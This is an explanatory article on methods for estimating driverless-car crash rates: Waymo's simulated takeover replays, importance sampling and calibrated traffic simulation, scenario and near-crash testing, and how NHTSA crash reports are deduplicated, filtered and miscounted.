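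The engineers therefore replace the other road user's recorded path with one generated by a model of how people avoid collisions. In the model, a person expects events to unfold in a certain way and reacts, after a delay, when they don't. The model also limits how hard the person can brake or swerve. Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, and uses different models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. The engineers then check again for contact, using the new path.

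If the two still collide, the engineers use the type of object, the impact speed and the angle to estimate how bad the crash would have been. They rate its severity on a scale from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for car electronics. S0 means they expect no injury, S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and S2 and S3 cover more serious harm. They also estimate whether an airbag would have fired. In a frontal impact, for instance, they assume it would if the vehicle's speed changed by at least 10 mph.

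The estimate covers only the first impact, although a car can then hit something else. Schwall and colleagues report that a later impact is worse than the first in about 1% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in the area where Waymo was driving, and in about 5% of the fatal ones. Leaving out later impacts should therefore have little effect on the total, but it matters more for deaths.

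### The Phoenix results

The published data cover 6.1 million supervised miles in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars drove in the suburbs east of Phoenix, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and the driverless cars stayed off the road in heavy rain and dust storms. The cars had 20 real contacts, and simulations of what would have happened without a supervisor's takeover produced another 27. In two of the real contacts, the supervisor had taken over and the simulation produced a worse crash. Waymo counted these two as simulated, giving totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

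| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, no injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| S1, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| S1, airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 47 |

The 47 contacts amount to about 7.6 per million miles. Counting only the 20 real ones gives 3.2, so a developer who relied on the supervised crash count would have missed more than half of the estimated total. The gap is wider for more serious outcomes, since 13 of the 17 contacts with an appreciable risk of injury were simulated.

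Supervision also changed which types of crash appeared in the record. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, which a supervisor can do little to prevent. Angled collisions, which typically happen at intersections, accounted for only one actual contact but 14 simulated ones. Someone who looked only at the actual contacts would therefore have missed most of the evidence about crossing traffic.

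The worst of the 47 was a simulated crash with a car that turned left across the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked and slowed by 12 mph before the impact, whose severity was close to the boundary between S1 and S2. In all eight contacts severe enough to deploy an airbag, Schwall and colleagues attribute a traffic violation or other error to the other driver.

In *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, Templeton (2020) accepted most of that account and argued that Waymo should deploy at once. But he noted that the supervisors had avoided the simulated crashes, so better driving could have prevented them regardless of who was legally at fault. He also suspected that the cars' cautious driving might have caused some of the rear-end collisions. Waymo replied that it had looked for such an effect and did not believe it was causing a significant number of crashes.

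In simulation, fewer than one takeover in 1,000 appeared to have prevented a contact. Since at least 27 appeared to, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 230 miles or so. In California the year before, Waymo had reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles. The roads were different, but much of the gap probably comes from what was counted, because the Phoenix analysis included every switch to manual driving. A company's disengagement rate could therefore vary greatly with the definition used.

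The data provide little evidence about severe crashes. Even if every simulated outcome was correct, having no S2 or S3 events in about 6.2 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 0.49 per million miles, more than twice Waymo's present human benchmark for serious-injury crashes. According to Schwall and colleagues, Waymo relied on other tests for such events, including staged scenarios on closed courses.

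### Where the estimate can fail

Waymo's reaction models produced a single response to each situation, so every takeover counted as either one contact or none, although real drivers' responses vary. If a driver would have braked in time nine times out of ten, the takeover should count as a tenth of a contact, but it counts as zero if the model uses a typical reaction time. Conversely, a takeover that would probably but not certainly have led to contact is overcounted as one. These errors may not cancel out, because nearly all takeovers were counted as zero. An average missed risk of only one in 1,000 across 27,000 takeovers would add 27 contacts and nearly double the simulated total. Schwall and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest giving each takeover a probability of contact, though this would make the method more complex.

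The assumptions can also make the estimate too high. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so they kept that car on its recorded path. The assumption is reasonable, but the driver might have swerved at the last moment.

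The engineers use a reaction model only after they find an overlap with someone's recorded path, so they can miss collisions that a takeover prevented. Suppose a supervisor takes over and brakes sharply, and a nearby cyclist notices and stops. Because the replay uses the cyclist's recorded path, it may have no overlap, and the takeover will then count as harmless. Without the takeover, the cyclist might have kept going and collided with the car.

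The estimate also depends on when supervisors take over. If a supervisor intervenes long before any danger develops, the replay has to predict the behavior of everyone nearby for longer, and Waymo built its reaction models for the first few seconds. A replay that ends too soon will miss any later crash. Late takeovers make the estimate more reliable, because the recording includes more of what the system did, but they expose people on the road to more risk. Changing supervisors' instructions could therefore alter the estimated crash rate even if the software stayed the same.

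Replaying old takeovers with new software can show whether an update fixed a known problem, but it can introduce another error when used to estimate crashes. Waymo's developers study takeovers that expose a weakness, change the software, and keep the events in a library for testing later versions. A new version may therefore avoid all 29 simulated contacts because its developers worked on those situations, and still do badly in situations they have not seen. Schwall and colleagues avoided this error by using the software that was on the car at the time, so their figures mainly described the system of 2019, although Waymo published them in late 2020. A fairer test of a new version would use recent takeovers that its developers had not worked on.

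Even then, each replay starts from the position where the old software had put the car. A new version might have slowed down a block earlier and never reached that position, or it might get into trouble in places where the old one never needed help. Recordings of the old version contain no takeovers in those places, so the company also needs supervised miles with the new one.

The most direct check is to compare the estimate with crashes in driving without supervisors, but the 65,000 driverless miles were too few for that. At 7.6 contacts per million miles, that distance would produce about half a contact on average. Waymo had one, when a car hit a slowing Waymo from behind. The company also chose the end date of the data to include this collision, so a rate calculated from those miles is misleadingly high.

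Waymo's first million driverless miles provide a better check. The cars had 20 contacts, more than two and a half times the Phoenix estimate of 7.6 per million miles, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. A company that had used the Phoenix estimate as its forecast for those miles would have expected about eight contacts. The gap does not prove that the simulation was wrong, because the software had changed and the cars were also driving on other streets.

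## What simulated miles can add

A replay can only start from a place that a real car has reached. Synthetic simulation removes that limit. A computer model generates the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians and moves them through a whole trip, and the driving software drives among them. Developers can test a release this way before installing it in any car, without risk to anyone and over more miles than any fleet could drive. In 2020, Waymo was simulating millions of miles of driverless operation every day, including reruns of recorded drives, while its cars had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads in total.

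But a simulated crash rate is a rate for the modeled world. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sampling error, from running a limited number of tests, from the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the system's true failure rate in the simulator and its true rate on the road. Suppose a billion simulated miles produce 1,000 injury crashes, or one per million miles, with a 95% margin of error of about 6%. If the simulated drivers run red lights less often than real ones, the road rate might be 1.5 per million miles. Simulating ten billion miles would cut the margin to about 2%, but the estimate would still be close to one per million.

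Much of the bias comes from modeling people, which is harder over a whole trip than over the few seconds of a replay, as Schwall and colleagues point out. Simulated sensor data can also be too clean, and some simulators leave out the sensors. A simulator also contains only the hazards its builders added or drew from their data. One that gives the software perfect information about nearby cars could run for a billion miles without producing anything like the apparent shutdown of Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan.

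### Making rare crashes frequent

Even in a simulator, a good system crashes so rarely that waiting for crashes wastes most of the computing. Importance sampling reduces this waste by simulating dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then correcting the results for the difference.

Let x stand for everything the other road users do in one simulated trip. P(x) is the probability of x in the model of normal traffic, and c(x) is the chance that the system crashes if x happens. The crash rate per trip is

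R = Σ P(x) × c(x).

Now suppose the tester uses altered traffic, in which x has probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) does not change the sum:

R = Σ q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × c(x).

This is an average over the altered traffic, with each trip multiplied by a weight, w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x). After n altered trips, the estimate is

R ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if trip i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every x that could occur in normal traffic and lead to a crash.

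Suppose that in normal simulated traffic another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and the system crashes in 20% of those cases. Its true rate in the simulator is 2 crashes per 100,000 trips. The tester makes the car cut in on half of all trips, so each trip with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 trips there are about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or 2 per 100,000, which matches the true rate. Getting 100 crashes in normal traffic would have taken about 5 million trips.

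The example also shows how the method can mislead. If real drivers cut in on 3 trips in 10,000, the road rate is 6 per 100,000, but running more simulations will only bring the estimate closer to 2 per 100,000.

A different problem arises if the system also crashes on 1 in 100,000 of the trips without a cut-in, perhaps because of a software fault that the tester hasn't thought of. The true simulated rate is then 3 per 100,000. But a test of 1,000 trips includes only about 500 without a cut-in, so it has a 99.5% chance of missing the fault and giving an estimate of about 2. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single crash with a weight of about 2 would push the estimate to about 200 per 100,000, nearly 70 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that these errors balance over many repetitions, but nearly every individual test gives too low a number.

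### The 2023 speed-up

The best-known use of this method for driverless cars is by Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Nature published in 2023. They trained a neural network to decide when a simulated car should make a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes and make it harder for the network to learn from those that do, so the researchers discarded the uneventful moments (99.3% of the time steps in one experiment) and trained only on the rest.

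One study tested a driving model on simulated highway trips of 400 meters. In normal traffic the model crashed about once in 6 million trips, so estimating that rate to within 30% would have taken 190 million trips. In traffic altered to make crashes more common, it crashed about once in 310 trips, and the same estimate took an average of 91,000 trips, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of trips needed fell by less than the 20,000-fold increase in crashes because the crashes had very different weights, which made the average less stable.

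Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while software fed it the positions of virtual cars. Reaching the same precision took about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The upper end of their published speed-up range, 1,000 to 100,000 times, comes from these track tests.

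They call the estimate "unbiased", meaning that it has the same expected value as one from their normal simulated traffic. They checked this against 234 million trips in that traffic, and the weighted rates agreed for each type of crash. The check was worth doing because another version of their training method underestimated the crash rate. But it compared one simulation with another, so applying the estimate to real roads depends on their argument that the normal traffic represents reality because they built it from recorded driving.

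### Calibrating simulated drivers to real crashes

Recorded driving contains very few crashes, so a traffic model that reproduces it well can still have the wrong crash rate. Several of the same researchers address this in a two-part study from October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of ordinary driving and adds human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of briefly ignoring one of the six nearest road users. These lapses cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

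They then adjust the probability of each kind of error until the simulated crashes resemble real ones. If A(k,i) is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and I(i) is the factor by which they multiply the probability of that error, the predicted frequency of type k is

R(k) = Σ A(k,i) × I(i), summed over the errors.

An optimizer finds the factors that bring these predictions closest to the real frequencies. For example, suppose inattention to the car ahead causes all the simulated rear-end crashes, and the simulation has 2 of these crashes per million miles while the real records have 3. The factor for that error is then 1.5.

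The formula assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors. That assumption fails when a crash needs two errors at once, such as one driver drifting out of a lane while another isn't looking. If 90 of 100 crashes need one error and 10 need two, doubling the error probability produces 180 of the first kind and 40 of the second, for a total of 220 instead of the 200 the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes. They limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation, and repeat the adjustment until the results settle.

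After calibration, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the method adjusts the drivers' errors to fit crash statistics. Predicting crashes in a city whose records were not used in the adjustment would be a harder test. Even then, the simulation could produce the right number of crashes from the wrong driver behavior. Real drivers also speed, drink and misjudge gaps, and a driverless car may handle a speeding driver worse than one who briefly ignores it.

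### Autoware's simulated crash rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results from about 3,500 laps that Autoware drove in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has traffic lights and three roundabouts. The laps were simulated in daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph. After reweighting, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

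Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already reported the figure in an earlier version of the work. Two months before that, *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on the simulator, put Autoware's rate at 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles and the human rate at 1.86 per million miles.

A drop of more than a quarter from one estimate to another matters little when the gap is a thousandfold, and even much larger errors would not change the conclusion that Autoware was far from ready. But a company with a good system may need to know whether a release is 20% safer than human drivers or than the previous release, and the simulator's bias must be well below 20% to show that.

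In these tests, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users and bypassed its perception software, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by the car failing to detect something. They did the same when they ran the software in a real Lincoln at Mcity, surrounded by virtual traffic. The car had various crashes there too, which supports the simulation of its movement and decisions but is not evidence about its sensors or real drivers.

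The laps also revealed faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a short list of test situations would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals. Findings like these can be correct and valuable even if the simulated crash rate is badly wrong.

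### Fixed scenarios and an attentive driver

Developers also test particular situations directly. A scenario is a short piece of traffic, such as a car cutting in, and a test case fixes its details, such as that car's distance and speed. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 skills in 783 cases, running each case three times, and failed it on a skill if it had even one collision in that skill's tests. They left out cases that were trivially easy or impossible, and chose more cases from the hardest part of the remaining range.

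Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It failed the one on pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, with collisions in 79% of runs, and the one on left turns across oncoming traffic, with collisions in fewer than 3%. Both failures count the same in a tally of passes. The percentages are more informative, but they aren't collision rates for ordinary driving because the researchers chose so many difficult cases.

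A result can also be compared with what a good human driver would have done in the same situation. For this, Waymo uses a model called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, which is more attentive than any real person can always be. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the model's response times come from data on human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began, and they vary with how quickly the danger became apparent. Waymo can make the standard stricter by choosing a shorter response time.

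Waymo puts both its system and the NIEON model through simulated situations in which someone else creates the danger, and compares how many collisions each has and how many would cause injury. In the published results, as reported by The Robot Report, NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Out of every 100 crashes in the set, the model would therefore still have had 38 and Waymo's system 25, about a third fewer. Waymo (2022) said it had used such tests before removing human drivers in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and for new releases since then.

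This is a demanding comparison, and it can expose a weakness in emergency braking or steering long before the car has driven enough miles to reveal it. But because the system only responds to other people's mistakes, the test omits crashes the system causes and doesn't measure how often it gets into these situations. A car that leaves too little room may avoid 75% of potential crashes and still have more crashes per mile than one that avoids 60% but rarely comes close to crashing.

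### From a pass rate to a rate per mile

To turn scenario results into a crash rate, a developer has to know how often each scenario occurs. If the system meets scenario i an average of f(i) times per mile and crashes in a share s(i) of those encounters, its rate per mile is

R = Σ f(i) × s(i).

The following invented example applies the same test results to two cities.

| Scenario | Share ending in a crash | Encounters per million miles, city A | Encounters per million miles, city B | Crashes per million miles, A | Crashes per million miles, B |
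|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 1 in 100 | 50 | 400 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Both | | | | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A tester who ran equal numbers of both scenarios would report a pass rate of about 99.5% for either city, although the crash rate in city B is nearly twice as high. The tester also has to run the cases within each scenario in realistic proportions or reweight them. The calculated total excludes crashes from any scenario that nobody included, however common those crashes are on the road.

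Zhao and colleagues make the same argument using an older idea from software engineering, the operational profile, which describes how often a system will meet each kind of input. Ordinary driving samples from this profile automatically. Because scenario tests do not, covering every scenario on a list does not establish how much risk remains.

They also question the common belief that scenario tests are always better than random sampling at finding faults. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests of each of 100 types of scenario, and a fault appears in 1% of cases of one type. The tests have a 63% chance of finding it. If that type makes up only 1 in 10,000 situations on the road, a random sample of the same size, 10,000 situations, would include about one case and have a 1% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up a fifth of situations, the sample would include about 2,000 cases and almost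 certainly find the fault. Scenario tests are therefore most useful for rare situations that the developer has thought to include. Faults in common situations also cause most crashes, so fixing many obscure faults may do less for safety than fixing one common one.

### Near-crashes as a substitute

Another way to get more data is to count near-crashes, which occur much more often than crashes both in simulation and on the road. Two common measures for identifying them are time to collision and post-encroachment time. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed, so a car 20 meters away and closing at 10 meters per second is 2 seconds from a collision. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a piece of road and another entering it. Liu and colleagues treat an interval of less than 1 second as aggressive and 1.5 to 2 seconds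 as normal.

These thresholds describe how close a conflict came, and turning them into injuries requires two further quantities:

injury crashes per mile = near-crashes per mile × share that become crashes × share of crashes that injure someone.

Suppose human drivers have 500 near-crashes per million miles, 1 in 100 near-crashes becomes a crash, and 1 in 5 crashes injures someone. Human drivers would then have one injury crash per million miles. A driverless system with 250 near-crashes per million miles would have half as many injury crashes if the other two rates stayed the same. But if it braked so badly in emergencies that 1 in 25 of its near-crashes became a crash, it would have twice as many injury crashes as human drivers.

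The assumption that the shares stay the same is hard to defend for a new kind of driver. Even for one system, Autoware, they varied widely between test scenarios. When another car merged into a roundabout, 102 runs ended in a collision, and another 104 avoided one but had a post-encroachment time that the researchers classed as aggressive. When pedestrians used a crosswalk, six runs were aggressive by the same measure and none ended in a collision. These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the ratios don't apply to ordinary driving, but a single conversion factor would have been wrong for at least one of the two scenarios.

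Reaction time would have been an even worse guide at the roundabout. Autoware began to brake within 1.5 seconds in 82 of the 102 collisions, which is quick enough by human standards, but it braked far too gently in nearly all 102. Near-crashes are still useful for finding faults and comparing two similar releases. To predict injuries from them, a developer would have to show that the conversion holds for the system and type of conflict in question.

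### Checking a simulator against the road

Near-crashes are also frequent enough to test the simulator itself. Zhao and colleagues propose running comparable situations on the road and in simulation, and accepting the simulator only if the two failure rates differ by less than a chosen amount, at a chosen level of confidence. In their invented example, near-crashes occur in 17 of 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 in simulation (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the gap is less than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, still too low. The simulator passes only after its builders improve it and its rate rises to 2.9%.

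Another 50,000 simulations with the approved simulator give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval excludes the 3.4% observed on the road, but the two results are compatible because the road sample is small and its own interval runs from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The narrow interval reflects uncertainty only about the simulator's rate, and the interval for the road rate is still more than ten times as wide.

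Two rates can also agree when the near-crashes behind them are quite different, so the comparison should cover each type of conflict separately. It matters more if the simulator misses hazards that occur on the road than if it produces hazards that don't. For crashes, the method still has the problem it was meant to avoid. A small road sample will usually contain no crashes, so a simulator that also produces none will appear to agree with it. Zhao and colleagues recognize this and suggest adding evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and development.

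The most convincing check of a simulator would be a forecast made before a release. The developer would record the software version, the streets, the definition of a crash and the expected number of each type, leave the forecast unchanged once crashes started to come in, and then compare the expected numbers with the actual ones. If the simulator predicted 20 crashes and the fleet had 35, chance would be a poor explanation, because a true average of 20 produces 35 or more less than once in 500 times.

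In the published checks described above, Feng and colleagues compared one simulation with another, and Liu and colleagues compared simulated human drivers with crash records. Waymo checked parts of its simulator on closed courses, for example by testing whether a real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. These are useful tests of components, but none compares a forecast for a driverless fleet with its later crashes. The nearest comparison is between Waymo's Phoenix estimate and its first million driverless miles, but that estimate came mostly from real driving, not synthetic traffic.

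Waymo now has enough driverless miles to check a simulated forecast of its injury-crash rate to within 20%. That takes about 96 crashes, or about 143 million miles at its published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is roughly half of what its cars have driven. The miles would have to come from similar software and streets, so a company could test its forecasting method over a series of releases more easily than it could test any single forecast. No fleet has had enough fatal crashes for the same check on deaths, so a simulated death rate still depends on assumptions that road data can't yet test.

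## How driverless-car crashes and miles are counted and miscounted

The crash and mile counts in a crash rate both come mainly from company records. In the US, the main public source for crashes is a file that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, compiles under its Standing General Order. NHTSA has no matching file for miles.

### From an impact to a line in the federal data

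When a driver runs into the back of a driverless car waiting at a red light, the car's sensors and cameras record the impact, so the company usually learns of it quickly and then has to decide whether to report it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A driverless car counts as involved even if it touches nothing, for example when it brakes abruptly and someone claims that this made two other vehicles collide.

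The crash must happen on a publicly accessible road, and the driving system must have been active during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second rule, the data would leave out crashes in which a human took control just before the impact. But the rule also includes crashes that happened while a human was driving, which researchers have to remove.

A company must report a crash once it has notice of it, whether from the car, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The report is due within five days if the crash kills someone, sends someone to a hospital for treatment, deploys an airbag or leads to a tow, or if any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. Reports of less serious crashes are due by the 15th of the following month.

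The company fills in a form with fixed fields, such as injuries and damage, and writes a narrative of the crash. NHTSA adds identification numbers, removes personal information and publishes the report as a row in a spreadsheet. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page with the data, warns that first reports may be incomplete. A company that receives new information may have to file an update, but it doesn't have to look for any. If a passenger's neck starts to hurt the next day and nobody tells the company, the report will still show no injury.

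Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the driving system's version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Withholding the version makes it harder for outsiders to calculate a separate crash rate for each release.

### The higher threshold since June 2025

Until June 16, 2025, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report crashes that caused even the slightest property damage. The current order sets a $1,000 property-damage threshold for crashes that don't meet the five-day criteria. Below that amount, a company must still report a crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, explains that the agency wanted to filter out many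 incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. In the agency's experience, reports of minor damage were less likely to lead to useful action.

Suppose a fleet has 100 two-vehicle crashes a year that cause less than $1,000 of damage and meet none of the five-day criteria. In 75 of them, the other vehicle hits the driverless car. Under the old order, the company had to report all 100. Now it must report only the 25 in which the driverless car hits the other vehicle. The reported count falls by three quarters although the driving is the same, and the share of reported crashes in which the driverless car hit the other vehicle rises from 25% to 100%.

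Waymo (2025), the release notes for the company's safety data, calls this reporting requirement asymmetric. No human benchmark has the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate for all crashes, including the most minor, with a human rate. It did not expect the rule change to affect its figures for crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it considered all of those crashes still reportable.

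Under the order as worded, a company does not have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its driverless car, does less than $1,000 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that doesn't need hospital treatment. This gap could slightly lower injury counts based on the federal file, but it should not affect airbag counts.

The threshold may also affect companies differently. A bump that only scratches an ordinary car can break an exposed sensor and push the damage above $1,000. A company with expensive sensors near its cars' corners may have to report impacts that a competitor can leave out.

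### From 1,692 records to 736 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has published a detailed example of how to clean the federal file. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, all before the threshold rose.

These records described 977 distinct incidents. Some records updated earlier reports, and others were duplicates, because the old order required every company with responsibility for a vehicle to file. General Motors filed a second report for each incident involving its robotaxi company, Cruise, and the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers did the same for crashes in supervised driving. Counting each record as a separate crash would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%.

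NHTSA gives reports of the same incident a shared number, but the number can be missing or wrong if a company enters vehicle details incorrectly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested these numbers on a later version of the file, with incidents up to August 2026. They linked 149 groups of Cruise and General Motors reports and missed only five pairs of duplicates among 2,668 incidents. Duplicates are therefore a serious problem only for people who ignore this number.

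Teoh and colleagues next read the narratives and excluded incidents that did not belong in a crash rate for public roads:

- 88 happened elsewhere, for example in a parking garage or hotel driveway.
- 76 were not really crashes, such as running over small debris or being struck by the arm of a parking gate.
- 107 happened while a human was driving.

Some incidents met more than one of these criteria, so the researchers excluded 239 in total, not 271. They kept crashes in which a supervisor had taken over only to avoid an imminent collision, because the system had been driving as the danger developed. They also dropped two other incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to use, which left 736.

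| What remains after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal file | 1,692 |
| Distinct incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the system active | 736 |
| Possibly police-reportable crashes | 159 |
| Of these, crashes in driverless operation | 105 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo vehicles | 64 |

Even careful researchers can get different crash totals for the same years. Jang counted 828, about 12% more than IIHS did. One likely reason is that Jang kept incidents where the report was unclear and excluded only those with evidence that they didn't qualify.

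### Which crashes would a human driver have reported?

Many of the 736 crashes were too minor to appear in human crash data, which also omit many crashes that drivers should have reported. To make the two datasets more comparable, Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

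Three researchers made these judgments. They accepted an answer when two of them agreed, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They always counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers judged that the complaint would probably not have led to a police report. They classed 80 crashes as police-reportable, 79 as "maybe" and 577 as not reportable. The first two groups make up the 22% they call possibly police-reportable.

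Including the "maybe" group is a cautious choice because it makes the driverless cars look worse. Of Waymo's 64 possibly reportable driverless crashes, only 25 were definitely reportable. Over the study's 50 million miles, counting all 64 gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles instead of 0.50.

As a check, the researchers looked at whether the federal data mentioned police involvement, such as an investigation or information from a police report. It did for 16% of the crashes they had classed as not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the reportable ones. This rise is good evidence that their categories reflect real differences between the crashes.

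The researchers also infer that the police may have received reports of fewer crashes than their categories imply, which would make their method conservative, but their percentages don't support this well. Applying the percentages to the three groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 classed as possibly reportable, and about half of the 180 come from the "not reportable" group. The police may sometimes attend a trivial crash because the car has no driver or because a company calls them, so their involvement can't establish what an ordinary driver would have done.

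Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because the number of narratives keeps growing. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge each crash using written rules. On crashes chosen to resemble the IIHS set, the model classed 27% as possibly reportable, compared with 22% for the human coders.

Jang also tested the model by editing narratives. When an edit added clear evidence, such as an injury or a deployed airbag, the model moved the crash to a higher category at least 94% of the time. But when an edit changed only details that the rules said to ignore, such as damage confined to a sensor, the model changed its answer in 18% of cases. A model can process a file too large for three readers, but errors this frequent could alter a comparison between two companies whose narratives differ in style.

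### Facts missing from the narratives

The companies also leave things out of the narratives they write, which is a problem for both human readers and language models. Jang compared the narratives with the fixed fields in the same reports. The model had classed 20 of 112 airbag crashes as not reportable, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the airbag. Similar omissions explained why it missed 18 of 241 injury crashes and 237 of 512 crashes for which the report named a police agency.

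The omissions may not have been deliberate, since the same reports gave the facts elsewhere, but they make a count based on narratives alone too low. The IIHS researchers avoided part of the problem by using the airbag field directly.

The narratives can also obscure which vehicle hit the other. The recorded area of contact indicated that the automated vehicle struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those that way from the narratives. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how companies frame events, and therefore used the contact fields for the main analysis.

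The form's fixed field for the worst injury can be marked "unknown", and Waymo at first left such crashes out of its injury count. In October 2024, after two outside readers had questioned its data, Waymo began to include those in which someone had reported an injury of unknown severity. Waymo says this change added four crashes from its earlier releases.

The company also added a crash to its injury count in which a rider fell off a minibike and the empty minibike then slid into a Waymo. The federal report listed no injury because the impact with the Waymo had not hurt anyone. Databases of crashes by human drivers would count an injury anywhere in the sequence, so including this one made the comparison fairer.

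Serious injuries are also difficult to compare because the federal form and the police use different severity scales. Waymo therefore requests the police reports on its crashes and uses their severity ratings, which are more comparable to the human data than the company's own first assessments.

### When "driverless" has two codes

To count driverless crashes, a researcher has to separate them from supervised ones, and the crash report form has a field for the type of driver or operator. Keeping only the reports marked "none" would miss Cruise's driverless crashes. Cruise, which ended its driverless operations in October 2023, entered "remote" for its driverless cars, while Waymo entered "none" even though its cars can also get help from remote staff.

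For 2021 to 2024, Jang found 456 crashes coded "none", and 455 of them were Waymo's. Adding the crashes coded "remote" raised the total to 576, including 121 from companies other than Waymo. A researcher who counted only crashes coded "none" would find no driverless Cruise crashes and, in the IIHS data, would miss 41 of the 105 possibly police-reportable driverless crashes.

Including both codes is usually better, but the field does not show whether a remote worker was steering the vehicle or only giving the system information. If the worker was steering, a human was arguably driving. Jang therefore gives results for both definitions.

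NHTSA's data also contain a more basic classification error. In the past, some companies reported driver-assistance systems, which need constant human supervision, as automated driving systems, or the reverse. NHTSA is working with them to correct this.

### Tows without serious damage

A tow is a common sign of serious damage, because people rarely tow a car they can still drive. But a fleet company may also tow a car that can't resume driving itself, for example because the crash knocked a sensor out of position. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Automated vehicles are hit by other vehicles more often than they hit them, but that doesn't explain why they would have five times as many tows.

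The number of crashes counted as severe depends heavily on the definition. Jang first counted every crash with a tow, an airbag deployment or at least a minor visible injury, which gave 1,052 of the 2,450 crashes in the full set. Counting tows only when they involved the other party's vehicle reduced the number to 384.

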